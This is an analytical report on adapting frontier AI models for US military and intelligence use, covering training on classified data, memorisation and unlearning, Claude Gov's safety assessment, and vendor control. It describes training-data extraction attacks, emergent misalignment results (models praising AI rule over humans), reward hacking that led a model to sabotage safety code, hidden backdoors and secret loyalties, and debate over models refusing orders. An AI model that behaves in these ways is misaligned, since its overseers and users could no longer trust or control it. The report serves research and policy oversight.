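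Retrieval also can't solve every problem. A model may refuse to help even when given the right document, so adding documents might not have fixed the refusals the CDC encountered. The search may miss a relevant passage that uses a dialect word neither the model nor the search software recognizes. Fine-tuning makes more sense in these cases, and a lab can lightly fine-tune its newest model and use retrieval too.

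The case for a specialised model is strongest where the newest general model isn't available. A medic with a laptop and no network can't use a frontier model and has to choose among small models that fit on the laptop. EdgeRunner AI designed its product for this situation, combining the fine-tuned model with retrieval from documents stored on the same device.

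## What changes if a model is trained on classified data?

A model trained on classified documents may reveal their contents to anyone who can query it, and the known methods for removing information from a trained model are unreliable. The Pentagon was discussing such training in March 2026, but neither it nor any lab appears to have announced since then that training has begun. If the training goes ahead, the resulting weights would probably be classified too, which would sharply limit who could examine them.

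### The plan of March 2026

The Pentagon plans to have AI companies train models on classified data, according to an unnamed US defence official cited by MIT Technology Review. The official expects the training to make models more accurate at certain tasks, according to the extract reproduced in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. Two people familiar with such operations said that a data centre accredited for classified projects would hold both a copy of the model and the data, which might include surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff with the right clearance might see it, but only "in rare cases". The Pentagon did not comment.

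This was the first known sign that makers of language models might train them on classified data, according to The Decoder. Earlier contracts covered only commercially available data and older computer vision models, which interpret images. The Pentagon intended to start with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, and see how well the trained models performed. That trial could show whether training helps but not whether the models leak secrets, because the data would contain none. The Pentagon could test for leaks by planting invented names, which researchers call canaries, in the training data and asking testers to extract them.

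Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* named OpenAI and xAI as the likely participants because both had recently signed agreements with the Pentagon. The eight agreements of May 2026 for classified networks added possible participants, but DefenseScoop (2026) reported that they are "for lawful operational use", a phrase that describes using the models rather than training them.

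The lack of news is only weak evidence that nothing has happened. In July the Office of Senator Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had released virtually no details of these contracts, and the government blacked out the later deliverables in the documents The Intercept obtained.

### Why learning a document differs from reading it

Suppose Tomas Varga, a clerk in a foreign defence ministry, secretly passes documents to the CIA. The reports that name him belong to a compartment, a category of secrets open only to people on a list, which in this case has 40 officers. An analyst elsewhere has a Top Secret clearance but is not on the list. She asks her AI system who in the ministry has been supplying information about missile purchases.

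If the system uses retrieval, the search software checks the analyst's permissions and leaves out the reports on Varga, so his name never enters the model's input. Even if one of the 40 officers had asked the same question a minute earlier and received the name, the model's weights would not have changed, and the analyst still would not learn it.

Now suppose that the agency has trained the model on the reports. During training, a program gave the model a sentence from one of them, up to the point where Varga's name appears. For simplicity, treat the name as a single token, to which the model at first assigned a probability of one in a million. Training measures the error as the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

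error = −ln(0.000001) ≈ 13.8

The program then adjusted weights throughout the model to make the name more likely. After many passes through similar reports, the probability might reach 60%, with an error of about 0.5. This calculation did not use the list of 40 officers. What the model learned about Varga is spread across a huge number of small changes to weights that it also uses for grammar and geography, so the agency has no separate record to lock.

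The model may now give Varga's name when the analyst asks her question, even if she isn't looking for him. If she asks for a list of ministry officials who might be willing to cooperate, the model might put him at the top, and she might copy the list into a report that hundreds of people read.

Aalok Mehta, who previously led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, gave MIT Technology Review a similar warning. According to Engadget, his greater concern was that a shared model could reveal secrets to staff without the right clearance. He was less worried about secrets reaching the public, because only the military would use the trained models. Such a model could have many users. GenAI.mil, which may move to higher classification levels, had 1.7 million users by the end of June, Edwards reports.

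A filter on the model's answers would help only a little. To block Varga's name, the filter would need a list that includes it, and that list would be a valuable secret. An analyst who guessed the name and saw the answer blocked might also conclude that her guess was right.

### How much a model repeats

A leak is not certain, because models learn some facts poorly. In Yang and colleagues' comparison of fine-tuning with retrieval, continued pretraining on descriptions of new events helped one model only slightly. A model might barely learn a name that appears once in a large set of raw reports.

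*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) found that models repeated more of their training text when the models were larger, when the text had occurred more often in training, and when the user supplied more of the words that came before it. All three factors raise the risk for an intelligence agency, because frontier models are very large, a productive source appears in many reports, and a cleared analyst may know enough of the background to supply most of a sentence. Training on varied rephrasings, which helps a model learn new facts, would presumably also make those facts easier to extract.

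Fine-tuned models can leak personal details even when developers take precautions. For *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023), Lukas, Salem and colleagues fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, a small early OpenAI model, on court cases, health-care text and company emails, and tried to extract names and other identifying details. Differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any single sentence, reduced the leakage, but the models still leaked about 3% of the details. At that rate, a model trained on the names of 1,000 secret sources would expose about 30 of them, though the rate may be different for a modern model.

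An assistant that behaves well may still reveal its training text. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, 2023). After a while it sometimes stopped repeating and produced passages from its training data. The team extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages for about $200. OpenAI could block that attack, but the experiment showed that post-training had hidden the memorised text without deleting it.

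Testing for leaks is also harder than it looks, because a model may have learned a fact in only one direction. It might return nothing when a tester asks about Tomas Varga, but give his name when the analyst asks about missile purchases.

### Can the agency make the model forget?

The dependable method is to return to the copy of the weights saved before the classified training and repeat that training without the reports on Varga. In the earlier invented example of a 500-billion-parameter model, this would cost about $8,000 in chip time for fine-tuning or $4 million for continued pretraining. The agency could easily afford the fine-tuning, but it would also have to find every document that helps to identify him, test the new model and replace the old one at every site. Retraining would not undo any disclosure of his name that had already happened.

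Researchers have tried a shortcut called unlearning, which trains the finished model a little further so that it stops producing chosen facts. The results so far are discouraging. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger applied several methods to a set of facts. They then retrained the model on some of those facts and tested it on others that could not be inferred from the first group. The model recovered 88% of its original accuracy, so most of the information was still in the weights after unlearning.

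Compressing a model can accidentally bring back facts it was made to forget. Engineers often store each weight with fewer bits, a step called quantization, so that a model fits on smaller hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, studied unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's general usefulness. The treated models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83% after quantization to four bits per weight. A unit that compressed a model to run on a laptop in the field could restore a name that headquarters thought it had removed.

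Both experiments used small open models, and both methods of recovering the unlearned information require access to the weights, which the analyst doesn't have. Unlearning might therefore keep her from coming across Varga by accident, but it would not justify moving the weights to a less secure network or treating them as free of classified information.

### Three defences and what they cost

An agency could train a separate model for each compartment and let only the people on that compartment's list use it. Nobody new would then learn Varga's name. Training the models is affordable, but running many of them is more expensive. The weights of the largest K2-Horizon model take up 758 gigabytes, so running it requires at least ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Running a hundred such models all year would take 1,000 chips and cost about $17.5 million in rental, at $2 per chip per hour.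 With LoRA, the agency could keep one shared model and store a small addition for each compartment, which would be far cheaper and make the classified part easy to delete.

Separate models also can't connect facts held in different compartments, and connecting those facts is a large part of an intelligence analyst's job. An agency could train a model for each combination of compartments that someone can access, but ten compartments allow 1,023 combinations. In The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?*, Emily Harding of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls the general problem a Catch-22 because too much data creates a security threat and too little makes the tool less useful.

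The second defence is to filter the data, so that the agency would train one model only on documents that all its users may read. This depends on correct labels, and the Pentagon admits that many of its labels are wrong. In a memo of 5 October 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg blamed outdated procedures for "incorrect classifications", according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. An Air Force notice in August described high error rates and frequent overclassification. A filter that relies on these labels will discard harmless documents and let through any secrets that officials have marked too low.

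The memo orders a trial of AI tools to classify documents, with a first limited version due within 180 days, or by early April 2027. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) describes the trial's purpose as fixing how the department handles secrets in general. Better labels would make filtering safer, but the Air Force also still has about 140 million paper pages to process.

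Even if all the data is labeled correctly, facts that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. In 2024 the Pentagon's AI office was preparing a classification guide for language models. An official named Lugo told DefenseScoop (2024) that unclassified maintenance manuals and similar publications could be put together "in a way that will reveal more than we want to reveal".

Training can do some of this combining without anyone asking for it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned a model on the distances between known cities and an unnamed city identified only by a code number. The model could then say that the city was Paris, although no training document contained that fact. If an agency replaced Varga's name with a number but kept his office, his travel dates and the subjects he reported on, the model might still be able to identify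 him.

The third defence is to rely on retrieval instead of training the model on secrets. Access lists keep working, and officials can withdraw a document in seconds. This is already a business. Nicolas Chaillan, founder of the AI platform Ask Sage, told Fortune (2026) that helping the government use AI securely was "probably a $2 billion market". Retrieval handles dialects poorly and can miss relevant passages. It also fails if someone sets the permissions wrongly, though an administrator can correct them without retraining the model.

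Combining training with retrieval looks best on present evidence. An agency could train a model on dialect, abbreviations and document formats, using imitation reports or ones that every user may read, and leave names, places and operations to retrieval. This would lose some accuracy, but the cable analyst mainly needs the model to learn vocabulary in training, and she can get the facts from documents she is allowed to see.

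### Who could examine the weights?

No public US rule appears to state how officials should classify the weights of a model trained on classified data. ISOO (2026) advises agencies to involve their technology, security and classification staff when they decide whether an AI system may hold classified information, and to update their policies. Everforth ECS, a technology contractor, claims on its website that models trained on sensitive data "inherit the same classification" because an attacker could reconstruct some of the data from the weights. The company is arguing for locking such models down, so it is not a neutral source.

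The executive order on classification supports the same conclusion. Material that restates classified information in a new form normally takes the classification of its source, and weights that can reproduce a secret report arguably restate it. A blog post at Canisius University describes a hypothetical case in which a Top Secret model checks the answers of a model on a Secret network. If the checker found Top Secret information in an answer, the author argues, the model on the Secret network would itself be Top Secret, and staff would have to take it offline at once and start cleaning the machines.

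Weights trained on classified data would therefore be classified at the level of the most secret material in them, though this is a reasonable inference, not an established fact. This would be a bigger change than installing a model on a classified network. When a lab delivers a model that wasn't trained on classified data, it can keep an identical copy in its own offices, where any of its researchers can study it. After classified training, the only copies would be in government-approved facilities.

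Most of a lab's safety staff would probably lose access to the model. A US security clearance normally requires citizenship, and the labs employ many researchers from abroad. Even a cleared researcher would need to be admitted to the relevant compartments. OpenAI promises "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop" under its classified agreement, but doesn't say how many there are or whether they could inspect the weights of a model trained on classified data. The agreement also provides for engineers to work inside the military, and The Intercept found that they can be sent to combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. Their stated job is to help government staff install and use the system, not to look for hidden faults in it.

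The labs could recover some of this scrutiny by training a second, unclassified model in the same way on imitation documents and studying it openly. Researchers could use it to find faults caused by the training method, such as a general weakening of refusals, but not faults caused by the secret documents. They also couldn't learn from it whether the real model would name Varga.

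## Do the lab's safety tests and stated values cover the tailored version?

Anthropic has published one short safety assessment of a Claude Gov model, narrower than those for its commercial models. No other lab appears to have published test results for a national security version. Anthropic says its public statement of Claude's values doesn't fully fit some specialised models, and OpenAI has not explained how its equivalent statement applies to the models it supplies to the military. Tests of a parent model are a good guide to the capabilities of a lightly fine-tuned version, but a weaker guide to which requests it will agree to.

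### "The same rigorous safety testing"

When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said the models had undergone "the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models". It did not name the tests, so for eight months outsiders could not check the claim at all.

The first public evidence came in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which assesses the chance that the company's models contribute to a catastrophe. It describes the main Claude Gov model of the time as a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, "lightly fine-tuned" to refuse less in classified government settings. This is more precise than "custom fine-tuned" in the court complaint, and it means that Anthropic built at least this model from a finished commercial assistant.

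Anthropic tested the model with an automated behavioural audit. One AI model, the investigator, plays users and sets up situations in which the tested model might misbehave, and another model scores the transcripts. The investigator was a version of Claude Opus 4.5 that Anthropic had trained to refuse very little, since an ordinary Claude might decline to play a criminal. Because of technical limitations, the company used a somewhat simpler set-up than it uses for commercial models, though it believes this made no important difference.

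| Behaviour tested | Result for Claude Gov |
|---|---|
| Cooperating with apparent misuse | Significantly more, and in some cases beyond what Anthropic intended |
| Deception and sabotage | Little or no change |
| Character and "welfare" traits | Slightly worse on many, but within the range of earlier models |
| Remarking that it may be in a test | Less often than Sonnet 4.5, which did so unusually often |

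The first result matters most for how an agency might use the model. Anthropic wanted Claude Gov to accept certain requests that the public model declines, and the training made it accept others as well. Anthropic did not say which others, and it redacted a footnote at this point to protect its intellectual property. The chapter was about sabotage by the model, and Anthropic considered the finding relevant to misuse by people instead. But the report's chapters on misuse cover only chemical and biological weapons, and no chapter examines misuse such as an official asking for profiles of protesters.

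The last result makes the others a little harder to interpret. Anthropic expects that Claude Gov can still recognise a test about as well as its parent model but mentions it less, because models tend to bring up testing when deciding whether to refuse. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, and testers who read Claude Gov's reasoning now have fewer clues that this has happened.

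Claude Gov appears to have had less testing than a commercial model gets. Anthropic describes the assessment as "lightweight" and based only on behaviour. For commercial models, it also studies the model's internal activity, reviews the training data and runs SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks that measure whether a model can do something harmful without a monitor noticing. In the same report, Anthropic suggests that even a reduced audit of a new model built on an already tested base might include the behavioural audit, the training data review and SHADE-Arena. It reports only the behavioural audit for Claude Gov and relies on the parent model's tests for the rest.

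An appendix lists the alignment of the other Claude Gov models (how well their behaviour matches what Anthropic intends) as "unknown". The June 2025 claim of "the same" testing could still have been accurate, but less reassuring than it sounded. The Pentagon was using Claude Gov by March 2025, two months before Anthropic published its first detailed alignment assessment of any commercial model, so the earliest Claude Gov models could have had the same tests as the commercial ones without anyone auditing the alignment of either.

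### What other safety documents cover

No system card appears to exist for a government version of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. The commercial system cards still describe the model's abilities and tendencies if the government runs a commercial model unchanged, as it may with ChatGPT Mil. But they can't show how the model behaves with a different system prompt and different classifiers.

OpenAI has given assurances about its classified work, but not test results. It promises not to supply models without safety training and says it is "unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to enhance performance on national security work". These assurances leave unclear which safeguards count as key and whether anyone tested the version the military received.

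Independent review of Anthropic's assessment has been limited too. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's section on AI that automates research, but not the section on sabotage, which contains the assessment of Claude Gov.

This gap is awkward because governments are prominent in Anthropic's own account of the danger. The sabotage section considers eight ways a model might cause a catastrophe, including by distorting the information that reaches senior officials. Anthropic believes that, after the use of its models at AI companies, government use accounts for "a large majority of the remaining risk". It still rated the overall risk of sabotage as very low in February. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity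 incidents.

Anthropic says it isn't more worried about governments mainly because it has found no consistent harmful goals in its models. Its evidence that this remains true in government settings comes from "a few very lightweight assessments". It also assumes that no major government relies on Claude enough for the model to strongly influence high-stakes decisions, and says contrary evidence would cast doubt on its conclusions. But it does not monitor how agencies use Claude Gov, so it would probably have to learn of such reliance from the press or the customer.

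### Do the published values apply?

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and priorities that the company tries to train into its models. It covers only "mainline, general-access Claude models", and Anthropic says that some models for specialised uses "don't fully fit" it. This passage was still on Anthropic's website in May 2026.

Anthropic doesn't name the exceptions. Claude Gov is an obvious candidate because it is neither mainline nor open to general access, but the passage would also describe the reduced-refusal models the company keeps for its own tests. It is also unclear how much of the constitution an exempt model still follows. Light fine-tuning would probably leave most of Sonnet 4.5's character intact, so Claude Gov may follow the constitution in nearly everything except the requests it was trained to accept.

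Some parts of the constitution matter much more than others in a government model. Anthropic uses the constitution to ask Claude to refuse to help any person or group, including Anthropic itself, seize power illegitimately. Removing that instruction would change the model far more than just allowing it to summarise Secret cables. Anthropic has not publicly explained which of these changes is closer to what it did with Claude Gov.

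The blogger dbreunig (2026) argues in *We're Talking About Terms of Use, But the Issue is Embedded Judgment* that the public quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon was about the wrong thing. In dbreunig's view, a military buyer should worry less about the terms of use than about the values a lab trains into the model, since every lab makes such choices during post-training. A finding by the US District Court for the Northern District of California that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on the Pentagon's systems supports this argument.

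*The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) builds a legal argument on the same idea. Özden claims that to satisfy the Pentagon, Anthropic would have had to create new Claude models that were willing to carry out mass domestic surveillance and run autonomous weapons. Creating a Claude model involves expressing values, Özden argues, so the government could not compel Anthropic to do it, just as the Supreme Court ruled in *303 Creative v. Elenis* that the government could not compel a web designer to create a site with a message she rejects.

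The argument is weakest where it assumes that the existing model would have refused. Nobody has published a test of whether Claude Gov declines to help with mass surveillance, and Anthropic found that the model cooperates with more apparent misuse than intended. The Pentagon also says it never asked for a special model, so deleting two clauses from the contract might have satisfied it without retraining.

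OpenAI's counterpart to the constitution is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. A 2025 version lists a few red lines that OpenAI said would hold across all deployments, including that its models should never be used to facilitate mass surveillance. Read literally, that includes military deployments. But OpenAI's account of the classified agreement does not mention the Model Spec, and instead lists three limits, on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. It is therefore unclear whether the rest of the Model Spec, such as its guidance on when to decline a request, applies to models that OpenAI adapts for national security.

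### How much of the parent's evidence carries over

Anthropic justifies its short assessment of Claude Gov by arguing that much of what it knows about Sonnet 4.5 must also be true of a lightly modified copy. The argument is strong for some kinds of evidence and weak for others.

| Evidence about the parent | Light fine-tune | Model trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| What it is able to do | Mostly carries over | Does not carry over |
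| How it behaved during its original training | Carries over, as part of the model's history | Does not carry over |
| Its internal activity | Partly carries over | Does not carry over |
| What it refuses and how it treats users | Needs new tests | Needs new tests |
| Hidden faults from pretraining | Probably inherits them | May have different ones |

Evidence about dangerous abilities carries over especially well to a tailored version. When Anthropic tests how much a commercial model could help someone make a biological weapon, it uses a variant trained to refuse very little, because refusals would hide what the model can do. These tests therefore already measure roughly the worst that a more compliant version could do.

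The protections around the parent model do not carry over to Claude Gov. Anthropic's case that people will not use its more capable commercial models to make such weapons rests partly on classifiers that block dangerous requests as they arrive. Claude Gov's monitor cannot block anything, so the protection is that every user has at least a Secret clearance and works on an accredited network. That may be adequate, since a cleared officer is much less likely than a member of the public to be planning an attack, but it is a separate argument, and the parent's tests do not support it.

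Inferring Claude Gov's safety from its parent model's results is most doubtful when it comes to the model's own conduct. Anthropic considers the risk of "dramatic, subtle changes" in Claude Gov's tendency to scheme fairly low. But in the same report, it warns that alignment is "very sensitive to the details of finetuning" and that nearly every new fine-tuned model needs a fresh assessment. It exempts only very small adjustments that use less than 5% of the computing spent on fine-tuning the original and that it has good reason to think will not change the behaviour in question. Anthropic has not disclosed how much computing Claude Gov took. It did run new tests, so the two passages differ mainly on how much the parent's results can be expected to carry over.

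### When narrow training has wide effects

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a standard collection of ordinary instructions and helpful answers. The share of harmful requests to which it gave a fully harmful answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Training only on helpful answers had apparently undone some of the earlier safety training.

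In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight chosen questions, it gave malicious or disturbing answers about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. On a larger set of questions that the team had fixed in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

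Later work made the effect stronger and easier to reproduce. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained small open models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Some then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time.

For government models, the control experiments matter more than the headline rates. When Betley and colleagues changed the training examples so that the user asked for insecure code to use in a security class, the broad misbehaviour disappeared, even though the code was the same. They also trained a version of GPT-4o to comply with harmful requests, which refused far less but seldom gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. Claude Gov resembles this compliant version much more than the one trained on secretly faulty code, because a cleared analyst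 who asks for help with a Secret cable has a legitimate reason, and training a model to help her does not teach it to deceive anyone.

Careful post-training by the original lab also differs from these experiments in that the lab can mix in examples of good conduct, test several versions and discard the bad ones. OpenAI researchers found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a misaligned model's ordinary behaviour.

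But expertise does not remove the problem entirely, as Anthropic's own researchers showed in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real Anthropic tasks where it could cheat. Once it had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. Ordinary safety training afterwards improved its answers in conversation, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent, so a test that consisted only of chatting with the model would have missed it. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting worked much better, and largely stopped the cheating from leading to other misbehaviour.

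Both that result and the security-class experiment suggest that a lab should make the reason for an exception clear in the training examples. A government model trained on "this user is cleared and the network is accredited, so help with the Secret cable" should be less likely to become generally permissive than one trained on examples that only replace refusals with answers. Anthropic has not published its training examples, so outsiders can't tell which kind it used.

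The nearest comparison is Anthropic's other specialised model, a variant of Claude Opus that the company trains to refuse as little as possible for use in its own tests. The February report also assesses this variant. It almost never refused, even when a system prompt told it to. It was more lenient when judging other models' harmful behaviour, and much more willing to cooperate when a prompt claimed that it had already copied its own weights out of the company. Measures of deception and self-preservation rose modestly but stayed within the very low range of recent Claude models.

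Claude Gov's training is milder, and Anthropic reports that its side effects are too. The likely downside of lowering refusals this way is that the model helps with too much, while a complete change of character seems unlikely. This judgement is based on one audit of one version, and heavier training, such as continued pretraining on intelligence reports, would need much more testing.

A model pretrained for the government would need the most new testing. The lab could guess from similar training runs how the model would turn out, but it would start with no test results for the model itself. The model might, however, avoid a hidden fault that the lab's commercial model has.

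### Whose orders would it follow?

A model built for a single customer might also be loyal to the wrong people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that leaders who want to seize power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate, and that soldiers and officials have sometimes stopped them by refusing. If AI systems do more of that work and obey whoever is in charge, those refusals disappear. The paper distinguishes open loyalty to an institution's leaders from secret loyalty, which someone builds into a model without its other users knowing.

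Suppose someone fine-tunes the analyst's model to protect a particular minister. The militia's middleman in her Secret cable is the minister's brother, so the model leaves him out of its summary. Every other summary is accurate, so routine tests find nothing. To detect the loyalty, a tester would have to try a document about this family and compare the summary with the original. A public model with the same fault would have millions of users who might notice it, but a classified one has far fewer, and they can't publicly discuss what they see.

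There is no evidence that any lab or agency has done this. Anthropic wrote in February that it had seen no adversary successfully plant such hidden behaviour, known as a backdoor, and that it thought an attempt was unlikely to succeed. But it admitted that its limited view of government use makes it harder to test models in conditions realistic enough to be confident of catching a backdoor.

The company's August report added the argument that few people able to plant a flaw would want a catastrophe. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long review of that document, the blogger thezvi replies that someone could plant a flaw for a limited purpose and cause something much worse. The minister's protector, for example, may only want to hide an embarrassing relative, but his model would also hide the relative's part in a chemical attack.

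Open loyalty is harder to argue about because militaries normally want obedience. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". If a model refused an order because its training led it to classify the order as illegitimate, it would be exercising something like that veto, based on values chosen by an unelected company. The model might also be wrong, and a refusal in the middle of a lawful operation could get people killed.

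Davidson and colleagues propose that military AI should follow the law and that no single person should control it. This is a reasonable middle position, since soldiers too must refuse plainly illegal orders. But it is hard to apply because a model often lacks the information to tell whether an order is lawful. A request to track a phone looks the same whether the warrant is valid or forged. Training can probably handle flagrant cases, such as an order to arrest the members of a parliament, better than ordinary abuses of surveillance.

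The Pentagon also fears hidden loyalties, as Michael's memo about backdoors showed. He worried about a model that serves its maker, while Davidson and colleagues worry more about models that serve whoever commands them. Tests that can find a hidden loyalty to anyone would help both sides.

### What checks are possible

The simplest improvement would be for labs to publish an assessment of every government version, as Anthropic did for one. That assessment was about a page long and revealed no operational secrets. Labs could also list the parts of their constitution or Model Spec that a government model does not follow. Agencies might object that such a list would tell adversaries what the model will do, but a lab could describe each exception in general terms, such as "will assist with offensive cyber operations".

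Anthropic could let an outside reviewer read an unredacted version of its assessment of Claude Gov. It did this with a separate report, on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, for METR's review of March 2026. Anthropic cites intellectual property, not classification, as its reason for removing text from the Claude Gov assessment, so a reviewer would apparently need a confidentiality agreement rather than a security clearance.

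According to a passage that thezvi quotes, Anthropic also plans to keep comprehensive logs of its AI development and have AI search them for, among other things, training data that conflicts with the public constitution. This could expose a secret attempt to change a model's loyalties. But if the constitution doesn't fully fit a government model, the search would flag authorised exceptions along with unauthorised ones unless Anthropic also wrote down what that model is supposed to do.

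Finding a hidden goal in the finished model is harder still. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a concealed goal and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only prompt the model, failed. The government's own tests are closer to what the fourth team did, because they also rely on prompting.

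## Who controls a tailored model once it is delivered?

If a lab hands over the finished model, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, the customer has nearly all the control. OpenAI keeps more control under its agreement for classified work because it still runs the safeguards around its models. A lab that has handed over a model still decides how the next version will behave. In September 2026, a US appeals court ruled that this influence helped justify the Pentagon's decision to exclude Anthropic as a security risk.

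### Two ways to deliver a model

Anthropic has almost no part in running Claude Gov after it delivers the model to the Pentagon or one of the Pentagon's main contractors. The US District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that the company cannot then "access, alter, or shut down" the model or see what staff type into it. The model also doesn't change on its own.

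Anthropic has to train a replacement to change Claude Gov's behaviour, and the Pentagon decides whether and when to install it. The Pentagon and the cloud companies that host the model test each replacement before it is installed. They check its security, give it prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with baseline results and human answers. Anthropic responds to their feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

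Such tests should catch an obvious change, like a new refusal to help plan air strikes, because testers would ask for that help. A hidden change is much harder to find. Suppose someone trained the model to give wrong coordinates whenever a prompt contained a certain three-word phrase. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10,000³, or a trillion, such phrases, and a team testing 1,000 a second would need about 32 years to try them all. There are better methods than trying every phrase, but the tests the court described rely on prompts.

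OpenAI stays much more involved under its arrangement for classified work, announced on 28 February 2026. It says it keeps "full discretion over our safety stack", meaning the classifiers and other safeguards around the model. The models run only in the cloud, never on "edge devices" such as a drone's own computer. OpenAI says this set-up lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, but it has not explained what its staff can see on a classified network.

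| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's classified agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On platforms run by Anthropic's partners | In the cloud only |
| What the lab can change after delivery | Nothing | The classifiers |
| What the lab can see | No prompts | Enough to check its red lines, by OpenAI's account |
| What the lab's staff do | Respond to feedback from testing | Cleared engineers help the users, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop" |

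Anthropic and OpenAI would have different options if a military command used their models to plan an operation they opposed. Anthropic would not know about the operation unless someone told it, and it could do nothing to the installed model. It could only withhold the next version or train it to refuse similar work, which the Pentagon might notice in testing. OpenAI could tighten a classifier, which might stop its model from helping while the planning was still under way. OpenAI has not suggested it would do this, and its contract allows all lawful purposes. Still, the Pentagon's original fear about Anthropic, that a supplier might interfere in the middle of an operation, applies more to OpenAI's arrangement.

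### What OpenAI's terms say

The contract wording that OpenAI published bars the military from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause adds no requirement for human control beyond those rules. It also cites a 2023 Pentagon directive, but only for a requirement to test such weapons rigorously.

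OpenAI says the government couldn't loosen these limits by changing the rules later, because the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood when the parties signed. The published excerpt gives a date for the directive but not for "Department policy", and the full contract is not public.

The company also argues that a cloud-only agreement rules out fully autonomous weapons, because such a weapon needs a model on board. This is a good argument about a drone that has to keep working after it loses its radio link, but a weaker one about software that picks targets on a server and sends them to a weapon.

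The limits on surveillance became stricter within days. On 26 February Amodei had pointed out that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. OpenAI's first version barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but did not mention bought data. On 2 March the two sides added a ban on "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of US persons that expressly covers bought data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The amendment closed a gap, but because it bans only "deliberate" surveillance, it may not cover information about Americans that the military finds while looking for something else.

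Amodei had already dismissed the deal by then. In a memo to Anthropic's staff on 27 February, which the news site The Information later published, he called OpenAI's "safety layer" "safety theater" and much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying "straight up lies". His assessment was hardly detached, since he wrote it hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic and before OpenAI had published its terms.

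Some of his suspicion is reasonable, because a classifier is poorly suited to enforcing a contract based on what is lawful. It can recognise a request to profile a list of people, but it usually can't tell what legal authority the user has. OpenAI says it also relies on cleared staff, the cloud-only rule and the contract to cover what classifiers miss, and it considers this safer than relying mainly on a usage policy. OpenAI has the stronger argument on enforcement. Anthropic's two bans were stricter as written, but the company had no direct way to find out whether anyone had broken them.

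There is little public evidence of how OpenAI's arrangement has worked since. Neither OpenAI nor the Pentagon appears to have reported how often the classifiers blocked a military request, or whether the cleared researchers ever found a breach. The Pentagon also planned a working group of AI labs, cloud companies and officials to discuss privacy and new capabilities, but it doesn't seem to have published any results. The Pentagon seems satisfied. It included OpenAI in its agreements for classified networks in May, and in September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI's safeguards therefore probably haven't obstructed much work, either because staff rarely ask for anything forbidden or because the classifiers rarely catch it.

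### The demand for "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum ordering the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" provision in every contract to buy AI services. The order appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". A supplier that accepts the provision gives up the right to forbid uses that the law allows.

Anthropic was willing to drop its other restrictions but not its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to defending democracy and wrote that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical, but he objected that today's models are too unreliable to run them. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

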